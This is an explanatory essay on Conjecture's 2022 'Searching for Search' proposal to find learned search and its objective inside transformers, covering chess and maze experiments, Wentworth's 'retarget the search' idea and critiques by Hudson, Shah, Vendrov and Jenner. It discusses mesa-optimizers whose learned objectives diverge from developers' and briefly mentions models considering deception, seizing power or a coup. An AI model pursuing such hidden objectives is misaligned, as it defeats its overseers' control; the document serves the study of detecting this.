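# "Searching for Search": Conjecture's plan to find learned search inside neural networks

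## What the project was and how it ended at Conjecture

Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until it gives the right answers, but usually no one knows what procedure the network uses to produce them. That procedure might be search, which means narrowing a large set of possible answers or plans to one that meets some criterion. An ordinary chess program does this when it works through sequences of moves and keeps the best. In *Searching for Search*, published on 28 November 2022, NicholasKees and janus proposed looking inside networks for learned search processes. They had done the work at Conjecture, a London company formed that March to research AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

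The post contains no experiments. NicholasKees and janus called it a "loosely structured collection of thoughts and confusions" and admitted that they did not really know what search is. Their rough plan was for researchers to work out which properties a learned search process should have, given how the network is built, and turn those into predictions about its internal state. Researchers would then train networks on problems that seem to require search, such as chess or mazes, and check those predictions. Since nobody could be sure of asking the right questions yet, NicholasKees and janus also wanted tools that record many things at once, rather than experiments that return a single yes or no.

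Whether trained networks search at all is a separate question from whether anyone could detect it. Even a researcher who detected search might be unable to tell what the network was searching for.

### Background: transformers, interpretability and mesa-optimizers

The post is mainly about transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and the large language models that followed. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which goes through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for each possible next token. Writing a sentence takes one pass per token. Within a pass, information only moves from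 earlier layers to later ones and no layer can run twice, so the number of layers strictly limits how many steps the model can take one after another. This limit matters because textbook search algorithms repeat the same step many times.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. The numbers the network computes during a pass are called activations, and they come without labels. To read them, researchers often train a probe, a small model that learns to pick out one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the king is safe in a chess position. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) likens probes to an array of electrodes in a brain. Another method, the logit lens, requires less computation. It converts the state at a middle layer into the prediction the model would make if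 it stopped there.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace part of the activations from one input with those from another and measure how the output changes. Patching also needs careful controls. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a case study of a chess transformer with 270 million parameters, a probe could detect when a piece was pinned. Patching along the probe's direction changed the model's evaluation of the position, but two control experiments weakened the obvious conclusion about the model's behaviour.

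Alignment researchers care about search because of a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. NicholasKees and janus quote its definition, under which a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options (such as outputs, plans or strategies) for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A trained model that fits this description is a mesa-optimizer. A network that only behaves as if it had a goal does not qualify, because the definition depends on what happens inside the system.

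Training is itself an optimizer, since it looks for network settings that score well on the developer's objective. EleutherAI's short explainer *Mesaoptimization* warns that if training produces a second optimizer, its objective can differ from the developer's. Suppose a network learns to solve mazes in which the exit is always green. It may have learned to look for exits or for green things, and nobody could tell which during training. The difference would show up in the first maze with a red exit and a green wall. With a more capable system, the fear is that the difference will show up after deployment, when the system is already very good at getting what it searches for. If developers could find the search process and read its objective, they could check for this difference before deployment.

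### The chess project

Most of the public information about Conjecture's practical work on search comes from Michael Ivanitskiy, a PhD student in applied mathematics who interned under janus. In *Understanding Search in Transformers*, an undated proposal for a later project, Ivanitskiy describes an effort at Conjecture to find search in "a (fairly large) transformer trained on human chess games". The project turned out to be "a bit more ambitious than we expected". Ivanitskiy attributes this to a variety of reasons without listing them, but immediately adds that it was unclear what finding search would even mean, and that this was still an open question.

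In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, a collection of comments on the forum LessWrong, janus mentions a GPT-style model that is probably the same one. It had 2.7 billion parameters, ten times as many as the chess transformer in the pin study, and was trained from scratch on chess games in PGN, the standard text notation for recording moves. From casual play, janus estimated that it played short games at about 1800 Elo, roughly the level of a good club player, but the team never tested its rating. In long games it began to make moves that looked like nonsense, and janus guessed that it had trouble keeping track of the position.

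Neither janus nor Ivanitskiy says that this was the model in which the team hoped to find search, but it fits the description, and two such models seem unlikely. If it was, its trouble with long games may have made search harder to find. A model that reads a game as a list of moves has to reconstruct the board before it can compare continuations, so a bad move could mean that its search failed, that it reconstructed the board incorrectly, or that it wasn't searching at all. Anyone looking for search in its activations would have to tell these possibilities apart, in a model much too large to go through by hand.

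An earlier draft of the post, *Searching for Search (old)*, survives and is more definite than the published version. It has the tag "nicholas" and a note at the top that it had become "a bit chaotic". It relies on a distinction between selection and control. Selection tries several candidates and gets feedback on each, while control follows a single path, adjusting as it goes, and cannot undo its early choices. The draft uses "search" to mean selection, so a network that searches would contain a process that represents candidate paths, evaluates them and picks one.

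Selection helps much more with some problems than others, and the draft ranks problems by how "searchy" they are. Climbing a hill with only one peak is hardly searchy, because going up from any point leads to the top. Cracking a cryptographic hash is at the other extreme, because a failed guess doesn't help you choose the next one, so you can only keep guessing. Mazes are in between, because they have plenty of structure but you often can't tell early on whether a corridor leads to the exit.

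Chess is also attractive because training could build up search in small steps. Looking one move ahead beats not looking, and looking two moves ahead is better still, so each step would improve play. An opponent who punishes mediocre moves adds to the pressure. This is a sensible argument for looking at chess first, but it shows only that search would be useful to a chess network. The draft acknowledges that this doesn't establish whether training would find it.

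The draft then breaks Monte Carlo tree search, a standard handwritten method for games, into components to look for. Such an algorithm has to choose which position to explore next, represent it and add it to some memory, score it, and update the memory with the result. Every heading except the last has questions under it, such as whether the memory has to be a tree and whether the scoring can change as the search goes on. The last has only a "TODO". The part on how this might look in a transformer consists of two short notes, one on serial and parallel computation and one on the inability to reuse layers, followed by a reminder that it needs more ideas.

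The most practical passage is a comment at the end signed "michael", presumably Ivanitskiy, who argues that the group would have to decide what counts as representing a future state before talking about search in a transformer. If a network evaluates a future position and acts on that evaluation, there should be a causal chain from the activations that represent the position to those that represent the chosen move. This nearly specifies a patching experiment, in which researchers change the first set of activations and see whether the second set changes. But running the experiment requires knowing which activations represent a future position, and the team lacked that knowledge.

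By November the definition had widened. In the published post, NicholasKees and janus allowed that a network might search over threats, constraints or compressed concepts without ever representing a complete candidate solution. This is probably more realistic, but it also makes the idea harder to refute, because failing to find candidate moves in the activations is now only weak evidence against it.

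Nobody appears to have published results from the chess project, such as probe accuracies or patching experiments, or an account of what the team tried and why it failed. Ivanitskiy worked on the chess model while at Conjecture and gave feedback on drafts of *Searching for Search*, and janus left the company in late 2022, so some of the hands-on work had most likely happened before the post was published. One later reader, in a review below a copy of the post, understandably took it for thinking aloud in preparation for the actual experiments.

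It seems unlikely that Conjecture had a success and kept it secret. The company had a formal policy of withholding findings it considered dangerous, so the lack of published results doesn't rule this out. But Ivanitskiy and janus both mention the chess work openly, and Ivanitskiy describes it as having proved too hard.

### Why the work stopped

On 23 November 2022, five days before the post appeared, Conjecture's leadership published a review of the company's first eight months. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, wrote that most of the company's efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

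Leahy and colleagues reviewed those efforts one by one. The interpretability team had proposed polytopes, regions in the space of a network's activations, as a better unit of analysis than single neurons, but the idea's practical use had so far been "negligible". The most visible product of the conceptual research was *Simulators*, a post by janus that treats language models as simulators of many possible characters and processes. It had been popular, but experienced researchers had not found it very helpful. Leahy and colleagues regretted spending months on a single main output and said that this line of research had moved much more slowly than they expected. They were just as critical of their incubator for independent researchers and of the time senior staff had spent raising money.

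Neither the review nor the comments under it mention search inside networks, the chess model or mazes. So anyone who cites the review as the reason the search project ended is making an inference.

Some evidence supports this inference. Leahy and colleagues announced that limited funding had led them to concentrate on one unifying agenda, and that they were moving from "deep dives" to much faster cycles of research. A project involving a large chess model and a question nobody could yet state precisely seems very poorly suited to fast cycles. The researcher Alex Flint raised a similar worry in the comments, writing that progress in alignment had tended to come from people staring at a problem for a long time, and asking how Conjecture decided what to work on in a two-week sprint.

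But the new agenda was also supposed to combine interpretability, the understanding of language models, epistemology and research tools. Searching for search belongs under at least the first two, and the announced plan did not rule it out.

The review is more relevant to the form of the post. Leahy and colleagues had decided that the company polished its work too much, and they promised to publish things that were "much more imperfect, sometimes even stupid". The post appeared less than a week later, and its two authors hoped to make others "more confused so they can help". It could be an early product of the new policy, or the two could equally have been publishing their notes before moving on, which would fit the past-tense line at the top about work "carried out while at Conjecture". Both explanations could be true, and there is no good evidence for choosing between them.

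The most likely explanation is that the project was harder than the team had expected and depended on a few people, who left or found something they liked better. Ivanitskiy is the only direct witness, and only to the difficulty. No statement has turned up in which NicholasKees, janus or Conjecture explains why they dropped the direction, or says that they had decided to drop it. Rubi Hudson, who argued in *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) that the whole direction may not be worth pursuing, thanked both authors for their thoughts, but Hudson's conclusion doesn't show what they concluded.

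### Where the people and the company went

The same two authors were soon writing about a quite different subject. *Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) proposed speeding up alignment research by having people work very closely with language models while humans set the goals and did the steering. Its main example was Loom, an interface that generates many continuations of a text as a branching tree, so that the user can prune the bad branches and follow the good ones. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, coined the word "cyborgism", and several colleagues helped develop the idea, so the pair's interest in it probably overlapped with their interest in search.

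Even so, the change in method is striking. *Searching for Search* aimed to look inside the network. *Cyborgism* starts from the premise that people cannot directly access a model's internal knowledge, because neural networks are black boxes, and must work through its input and output text. Kees and Janus also describe the text generation of base models, which are trained only to predict text, as "thoroughly unlike goal-directed optimization". Someone who believes that might well feel less urgency about looking for hidden objectives in such models. Kees and Janus do not draw this connection, and it would not be strict, because a model could produce aimless text over many passes and still carry out some search within each one.

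Cyborgism found a small following. According to *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, 2023), participants in that year's AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two training programmes for alignment researchers, were working on it. janus supervised a group at SERI MATS and went on to write mostly about how base models behave, such as how well the base version of GPT-4 can guess who wrote an anonymous comment. NicholasKees, whose forum profile now gives the name Nicholas Kees Dupuis, later co-founded Mosaic Labs, which is building a discussion platform to help groups reason better together. The posts listed on that profile after *Searching for Search* are all on other subjects.

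Conjecture also changed course, presenting Cognitive Emulation on 25 February 2023 as its "new primary safety proposal and research direction". The aim was to build systems whose abilities have predictable bounds, which the company thought would be far easier than building a fully aligned general intelligence and a useful step towards it. Cognitive Emulation meant designing a system that people could understand, whereas the search project had tried to understand a system that already existed. NicholasKees co-wrote a list of questions about the proposal, which is among the posts collected under LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*. Many of the company's interpretability researchers left after the change, and by December 2024 Conjecture was publishing a roadmap for what it called cognitive software.

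On a personal project page, Ivanitskiy describes leading a team at AI Safety Camp as a continuation of the work with janus and NicholasKees, with the same goal of finding, understanding and retargeting search in transformers. Retargeting means giving a search process a different objective while keeping its ability. The main change was that the team would use small models and "toy" tasks instead of a large model and human chess games. By "toy" tasks, Ivanitskiy meant tasks with known solutions, for which a computer can generate unlimited training data.

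The basic experiment used mazes written out as text. Each training example lists which cells connect to which, then the target, the starting point and the shortest path between them, and the transformer learns to predict the next token. Ivanitskiy's proposal argues that if there are two plausible ways to leave the starting cell, a model that reliably picks the right one must in some sense have solved the maze before it writes the first step. The rest of the path, or at least some constraints on it, should then be somewhere in the activations at that moment, and a researcher who knows the correct path can look for it there. The chess team did not have this advantage, because in most positions nobody can say what plan a good player's move came from.

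Ivanitskiy also wanted to use mazes to study objectives. Every cell has a label drawn from a probability distribution $P$, and the training paths always lead to the nearest cell whose label is in a secret target set $T$. Once the model has learned this, the experimenter draws labels from a different distribution $P'$ and infers from the model's choices the set $T'$ that it is actually heading for. If $T'$ differs noticeably from $T$, the result is a small, harmless example of the failure people worried about with mesa-optimizers, in a setting where the intended objective is known exactly.

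Another variant would test how easily the objective shifts. The prompt would contain example paths to a different set of targets, $T_*$, to see whether the model then heads for the original targets, the new ones, either, or only those in both sets. Ivanitskiy also planned to try forbidden cells, to see how firmly a model avoids them when the example paths in its prompt pass through them. These tests would all use the model's behaviour to infer its objective. In the best case, the team hoped to read the objective directly from the activations, but Ivanitskiy did not consider this particularly likely. If the team found no good account of the search process, it would at least publish a post on what it had done and why that had failed.

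## The case for looking for search inside networks

If researchers found a search process inside a network and the place where its objective enters, they might be able to replace that objective as well as read it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this in August 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the name "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the AI's search process and the AI's internal concept of the target they want, such as what the user intends. They would then rewire the search process to take that concept as its objective.

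The plan assumes that the AI will have a usable concept of what people want. Wentworth bases this assumption on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. The plan also assumes that training will produce retargetable search, meaning search that takes its objective as a separate input. If both assumptions hold, researchers can overwrite the objective that training produced without having to decipher it. That would remove the danger of a mesa-optimizer whose objective differs from the developer's.

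Retargeting the search would not help anyone choose the right objective. Wentworth conceded that the plan was not robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Researchers would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was only partly formed. Wentworth added that an AI without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. That is reassuring only if dangerous abilities require such search, which Wentworth left open.

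NicholasKees and janus gave retargeting as one reason to look for search. They also pointed out that many accounts of how AI systems could become misaligned involve search. Both reasons depend on researchers being able to recognize search when they see it.

### What counts as search

NicholasKees and janus began with Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system as one that reliably moves towards a small set of target states from many starting points, even if something disturbs it. This definition works well for behaviour, but it is too broad for what happens inside a network. It would cover an image classifier, which takes in countless pictures full of noise and irrelevant detail and narrows each one to a single answer, though few people worry that an image classifier is a mesa-optimizer.

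The earlier draft used a stricter test, taken from *Selection vs Control* (2019) by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. Demski's main example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that constructs a candidate solution, gets a score for it and tries again, so that only the final answer matters. The main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which gets only one flight, so every correction matters. The two often occur together. A chess program cannot take back a move, so it is a controller over a whole game, but it chooses each move by selection. A good selection process also needs some control to decide which candidate to try next, because every trial uses computation.

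Demski thought that control was worth worrying about as well as selection. A system that used only control might steer powerfully towards a bad outcome without comparing options or representing a goal anywhere. Demski expected that such a system could be severely misaligned, though it would not explicitly plan a betrayal. Even a perfect detector for selection would therefore miss some of the danger.

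By the time they published, NicholasKees and janus had a different complaint about selection: people rarely search that way. Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, had made the same point in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). The post defines general search as anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing possible actions and checking their consequences is one way to do this, but it is very inefficient. People facing a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies.

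The published post therefore describes search by how much it narrows the possibilities. The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which counts how many of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. Each halving of the possibilities is one bit of optimization:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{all possible outcomes}}{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

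Picking the single best of $2^N$ candidates therefore takes $N$ bits. A classifier that picks one of 1,024 labels also makes a ten-bit selection, so this measure cannot be the whole definition. NicholasKees and janus used it to ask a more useful question about where the bits come from. They discussed two sources besides comparing candidates.

A search process can get bits by compressing the space. Chess masters memorize boards quickly because they see familiar groups of pieces as single units, which psychologists call chunks. A master might remember just the location of a common pawn formation, while a beginner has to remember every pawn. Masters also use concepts that apply anywhere on the board, such as the pin, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Such concepts throw away detail that rarely matters, leaving a much smaller space in which a larger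 share of the options are good.

NicholasKees and janus overstate the psychological finding when they write that the masters' advantage "completely disappears" on random boards. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled 28 samples of experts and novices and found a correlation of 0.41 between skill and memory for shuffled material, and 0.42 for games alone. Correcting for unpublished studies reduced the overall correlation to a modest 0.29. Their explanation is that some small chunks turn up by chance even on a shuffled board, and experts know more of them. This is good evidence for chunks, so the overstatement does little harm to the argument.

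The other source of bits is constraints. Before choosing an exact destination, someone planning a long trip can be fairly sure they will need a flight, and so will need to get to an airport. Similarly, in chess, every successful plan has to deal with any serious threat, so noticing one rules out a huge number of plans at once and turns part of the problem into a smaller one. The earlier draft also describes relaxation, which means ignoring some constraints, solving the easier problem and using the answer as a guide to the real one. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a rough guide to which corridor to try.

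Suppose there are 1,024 possible routes across a city, so choosing the best one takes 10 bits. A river runs through the city, and its only open bridge is on 32 of the routes. Noticing this narrows the choice to those 32, which supplies 5 bits without comparing any routes. Comparing the remaining 32 supplies the other 5 bits.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to find representations of complete routes in a network that solves this problem. At best, the probe will detect only the second half of the work, in which the network compares the 32 remaining routes. If further constraints narrowed the 32 routes to one, the probe would find no comparison, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not search. Compression makes detection harder still, because researchers recognize a representation by its regularities and compression removes them, which is why a compressed file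 looks like random data. NicholasKees and janus therefore expected the most efficient representations to be the hardest to detect.

### Where the objective would be

NicholasKees and janus were most concerned about general-purpose search, which can take on many kinds of problem and find ways to simplify each one. They argued that it would probably have a separable target, because a process that can search for many things cannot have one of them built into all its parts and must be given its target from outside. Handwritten algorithms already work this way. In Monte Carlo tree search, the target is a function that scores positions. In A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, the target is a location, and the algorithm uses the estimated distance to that location to decide which paths to explore first. A programmer can change the location without rewriting the algorithm.

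A network with only one overall goal might also need this flexibility. Trapping a knight may help it win a chess game, and controlling a certain square may help it trap the knight. If the network handles each of these as a smaller search, the same machinery has to work with several targets. But this would complicate Wentworth's plan, because a researcher would have to change the overall target without disturbing the temporary ones.

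The argument for modularity also draws on software engineering. When all the parts of a program depend on one another, almost any change breaks something. In a modular program, a programmer can change one module and only has to adjust how it connects to the rest. Gradient descent, the standard training method, improves a network through many small changes, and NicholasKees and janus suggested that it might favour modules for the same reason. I don't put much weight on the analogy, because gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights at once and so can coordinate changes that a programmer could not manage.

 

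Even if the target is separate, nobody knows what form it would take in a learned search process. NicholasKees and janus admitted that they did not know, and that they also could not say how the target guides the rest of the computation. The process might switch between several internal vocabularies, and much of its early work might not involve the target at all.

### Whether a transformer would learn to search

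Training can also supply bits. If training has built in the habit of heading for the bridge, a network gets the same 5 bits without searching for anything. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used a simple model to work out when it pays to leave the work to the network. Suppose training has $P$ bits to spend, and the network will face $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search in any situation costs $f(x)$. Training divides what remains among the $N$ situations, so each one gets a total of

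$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and training should favour the $x$ that makes this largest. To take invented numbers again, let every bit of search ability cost 50 bits of training. With 10 kinds of situation, adding one bit of search takes 5 bits of tuning away from each, which is a bad trade. With 1,000 kinds it takes away only 0.05, and search is well worth having. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. In particular, real situations overlap. A rule like "keep your king protected" helps in millions of chess positions, which makes heuristics a better investment than the formula implies.

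NicholasKees and janus relied on a related argument about compactness. A short program that searches through the consequences of moves could in principle produce the same openings as a thick book of memorized ones. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it might favour the program.

But the short program takes much longer to run. Hubinger and colleagues expected that pressure for short descriptions would encourage mesa-optimizers and that pressure for speed would discourage them. A transformer has a strict time limit because its number of layers is fixed.

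Search also loses some of its compactness in a transformer. A handwritten chess program contains one evaluation function and calls it thousands of times. A transformer's layers do not share weights, so a network that evaluates positions in an early layer and again in a later one has to learn to do it twice. A transformer could still run a wide but shallow search, since each layer can do many computations in parallel.

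The time limit applies to a single forward pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer get past this limit, because every new token goes through all the layers again. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found in tests that writing out steps helped only on problems thought to require many sequential steps. A search that relied on these written steps would happen partly in text, and researchers would need different methods to look for it there.

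NicholasKees and janus found another clue in the logit lens, which seemed to show transformers settling on candidate answers in early layers and then refining them. They suggested that a network might alternate between candidates and constraints. In chess, considering a tempting move could reveal a threat, which could then point to a better move. Later work makes this clue look weaker. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the early guesses are mostly common words, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that in some models the logit lens mostly returns the input token. The same paper supports gradual refinement, but a network can refine one answer without considering another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that the logit lens shows only correlations.

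NicholasKees and janus accepted that transformers might use only a "giant bag of heuristics". They thought good performance at chess would make search more likely, but that only interpretability could settle the question.

### How to look for it

All the methods in the post were proposals, starting with training transformers on problems that reward search. The earlier draft adds that the task should demand a very good solution, because a random walk will eventually get out of any maze but will almost never take the shortest path. It also says the network needs enough computation at each step, or a control process that needs less computation will do better. Finally, it suggests that having to predict others who are searching may help, as when the network learns from human games.

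The next problem is interpreting what a probe finds. NicholasKees and janus took their example from *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which studied the neural network in DeepMind's chess program. The paper used Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, to score positions from 100,000 human games for concepts such as king safety, then trained simple probes to predict these scores from the activations at each layer. A probe that succeeds may have found king safety, or something that usually goes with it, such as the number of pieces on the board.

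The AlphaZero study partly addresses this problem by also training probes on the raw input, where a piece count is already easy to read. If a probe does much better on a later layer than on the input, it must be using more than a piece count. But this comparison helps only with confounders already visible in the input, and the researchers acknowledge that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something closely correlated with it.

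Another result in the study supports the case for search, though NicholasKees and janus did not mention it. Probes could predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and became more accurate from layer to layer. The researchers concluded that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, before AlphaZero's handwritten tree search begins. Evidence of look-ahead falls well short of showing that the network compares several lines of play.

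Intervening on the activations is the obvious way to test whether a correlation is causal, but it is hard to change one concept without changing others. In chess, for instance, a queen pinned against its king cannot move out of danger without putting the king in check. Editing the activations directly is not limited by the rules of chess, but it can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, in which its output may mean very little. NicholasKees and janus asked whether anyone could make a network believe that 2 + 2 = 5 without ruining its arithmetic. They also cited early evidence that ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, did not carry an edit through to its logical consequences and had unintended side effects.

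Experiments can also test something narrower than the question that prompted them. A researcher may want to know whether a network proposes candidate moves, but a linear probe can only show whether the network represents them in a form the probe can read. A negative result is then little evidence about the original question, and a positive one may come from a correlation. "Searching for Search" mentions one remedy, the auditing game, in which one team builds a network with a known mechanism and another team tries to find it. This at least shows how often a method misses a mechanism that is present.

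Their more ambitious suggestion was "firehose interpretability", which meant using tools that record many things at once. They compared such tools to the microscope, which let biologists see things they had not known to ask about. They did not specify a tool or say what it should record.

They also hoped that recording enough variables would reveal causes without intervention. Correlations among three variables can sometimes show the direction of causation, which a correlation between two cannot. If A and B are unrelated but both are correlated with C, then C is probably an effect of both. In a neural network, however, the direction is usually easy to determine, because information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. It is much harder to tell whether a later layer uses a particular signal or only something else computed from the same input, and recording more signals adds more candidates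 to rule out.

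## The case that search is the wrong thing to look for

### A definition that rules out too little

Testing for learned search requires a definition that some networks would fail to meet. Rubi Hudson tried to write one in "Searching for Searching for Search" and came to doubt the whole research direction.

Hudson compared three procedures. Babble-and-prune generates random options, scores them and uses the best ones to guide the next batch. Gradient descent keeps a single option and adjusts it repeatedly. Binary search starts with every option and throws out half of the remaining ones at each step. The options can also be things other than actions, as when a process picks a good outcome and works backwards, or looks for a choke point that every route through a maze must pass.

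To cover all of this, Hudson defined search as a process that generates initial sets of options, repeatedly uses them to generate new sets, and ends by choosing a single action. Hudson then called this definition "useless" because it is far too broad to help a researcher decide what to look for. Like Flint's definition, it arguably covers an image classifier.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can only approximate a search that might need any number of steps. Hudson expected the approximation to be a series of heuristics, which might not resemble any recognizable algorithm. A researcher who looked for only one algorithm might therefore miss it. Demski's distinction between selection and control also becomes less clear, because inside a network both would be collections of heuristics.

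Hudson therefore suggested looking for the substeps of search, such as generating, evaluating, eliminating or merging options. Each is easier to define than search as a whole, and a researcher who found one could look for the steps connected to it. Tracking these substeps during training might show when a model begins to search. Even a partial record of the options a network considers could be useful, since some of those options might involve deception or seizing power.

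The substeps also have problems. Hudson admitted that merging two options is equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other, so researchers could describe the same computation in two ways. Hudson also thought that finding a substep would be strong evidence of search. That seems too optimistic, because a network can evaluate the current chess position without comparing it to anything.

Hudson wrote most of the post in 2022 but had become less enthusiastic about the idea before publishing the post in February 2024. Substeps now seemed to Hudson only a way to reduce the difficulties. Hudson wrote that the main lesson was that the direction seemed so "conceptually fraught" that it might not be worth pursuing.

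The best defence of the original post comes from the LessWrong reviewer who read it as preparation for experiments. The reviewer imagined a researcher who reads *Risks from Learned Optimization* and complains that it never explains what search is. The researcher then tries to define search, works out which kinds a network could implement, and notices the pitfalls in each possible experiment. Skipping these steps risks wasting a lot of resources, and publishing the work lets other people help.

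Conjecture's chess project supports the reviewer's point, since the team took on a very large model while it was still unclear what finding search would mean. But that point justifies conceptual work only as a first stage, and Hudson complained that this stage might never produce a usable definition. Researchers can also make progress by testing something narrower, as Erik Jenner and colleagues did in a later chess study that tested for look-ahead without settling the definition of search.

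### Whether training would produce search

In a comment under Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that the systems people worry about would contain retargetable search. He argued that retargetable search is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, so it should start with a low probability, and that the arguments for it were too weak to raise that probability much. He also argued that search is computationally inefficient compared with heuristics, and that training strongly selects for efficiency.

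A model that can do only $10^{15}$ operations cannot compare $10^{100}$ plans. Shah found it plausible that a model would compare ten plans, or even a million, but then most of the optimization would happen in choosing which plans to propose. Picking one plan out of $10^{100}$ takes about 332 bits of optimization. Comparing a million plans supplies about 20, so whatever proposed the million must have supplied the other 312.

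This is a serious problem for retargeting. Suppose someone changes a chess program's goal from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible, but leaves alone the heuristics it uses to propose moves. Those heuristics developed for winning, so the program will pick the best pawn-keeping move from a list that may leave out better ones.

Wentworth replied that the methods for proposing plans can be general too. The straight-line distance through a maze is a useful guide to any exit, so it depends on the environment but not on the goal. Shah asked why training would produce such general methods if the system only ever had one goal. Wentworth answered that a good search process calls itself on subproblems, each with its own target, and that researchers would need to change only the "outermost call".

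Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly work this way and that the efficiency argument didn't clearly apply to it, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to what they were trained on, with search in a more cursory role. Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether someone who could fully read and edit an adult human's brain could retarget that person. Shah expected not. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be quite different from a normal human, and pointed to a colleague whose job had ranged from prototyping an office to shipping books abroad by Christmas.

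Shah had earlier seemed more favourable to the idea of mesa-optimizers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave a roughly 70% chance that artificial general intelligence would be a mesa-optimizer if it arrived within two decades through essentially current techniques. He reasoned that gradient descent is too simple and inefficient for sophisticated learning, so it would have to produce a better optimizer inside the model. The two views may be compatible, because a model could learn efficiently while it runs without keeping its objective in a separate place where someone could replace it.

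The argument from compactness holds that training might prefer a short search program to a large collection of memorized moves. Ivan Vendrov criticized this argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), a few months before NicholasKees and janus used it in their post. He argued that it confuses how people choose programs with how gradient descent does. Programmers like short code because it saves them time. The shortest sorting program is probably bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order and is far too slow for long lists.

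Training a network is a different problem because, in Vendrov's example, the developer has already fixed the budget at 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Gradient descent adjusts the network's settings to give the best approximate answer within that budget. Any computation used to compare candidates can't be used for better heuristics, and Vendrov thought that gradient descent's bias toward short descriptions, if it has one, was much too weak to make up for the loss.

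Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Where there are no shortcuts, search requires little or nothing extra, and a preference for simplicity could favor it. Ivanitskiy plans to study small transformers on mazes. If one turned out to search, Vendrov would not be surprised, and the result would be weak evidence about whether a language model searches, because ordinary text is full of regularities.

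Much of the argument under Vendrov's post was about what "search" means. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best, while Wentworth meant general problem solving, which people mostly do without comparing complete solutions. Vendrov agreed that people reason this way but called it "not very search-like", since they might evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. The substantive disagreement is about whether training produces methods that work for a wide range of goals, and Vendrov's argument about compute is less relevant to that question.

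A commenter under "Searching for Search" suggested that models lie on a range from pure heuristics to general search. Language models might already contain small, specialized pieces of search that switch on in certain contexts. As problems become more varied, a model's heuristics fit less well and it uses search for more of them. On this view, researchers should be looking for those small pieces now. This also partly answers another commenter, who asked whether anyone who understood general search well enough to recognize it would already know how to build a general intelligence.

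The middle position is more plausible than either extreme, but it weakens the original motive for looking for search. A piece of search that works only for one kind of chess tactic may have its target built in, and a model with hundreds of such pieces may have no overall target for researchers to replace.

### Search without a readable objective

Jenner came to a similar conclusion after looking inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues reported that the network represents future moves and uses them. Jenner still judged the work "only mildly useful for AI safety", in reflections that the co-authors might not share.

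The usual safety case for studying learned search assumes a compact representation of the objective, but Jenner had not expected to find one in Leela. Any search in Leela would be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and the network could carry it out without any representation of the goal of winning. The team didn't explicitly look for retargetable search, but Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela had any.

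A process could search without representing what it is searching for. For example, a chess network could compare two lines of play using many small judgements, such as whether a rook is active or a king is exposed, that correlate with winning but don't represent it. A researcher who edited the rook judgement would get a network that overvalues active rooks, but would be no closer to giving it a different goal.

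One reader replied that researchers might not need the objective. If they could see the future actions that justify what an AI is doing now, they could tell whether it was planning a coup, even if it had no explicit goal. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might matter less than the post had implied.

Jenner also gave reasons for caution. Chess favours look-ahead unusually strongly, its rules are simple and known, and researchers can use stronger engines to find the correct reason for a move. With an AI acting in the real world, they might not have a single example where they knew for certain why it acted. Even in chess, the results could not show whether Leela was trying to win or pursuing something that usually accompanies winning. Jenner was reasonably optimistic that a lot more work could answer that question for Leela.

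### Search in written reasoning

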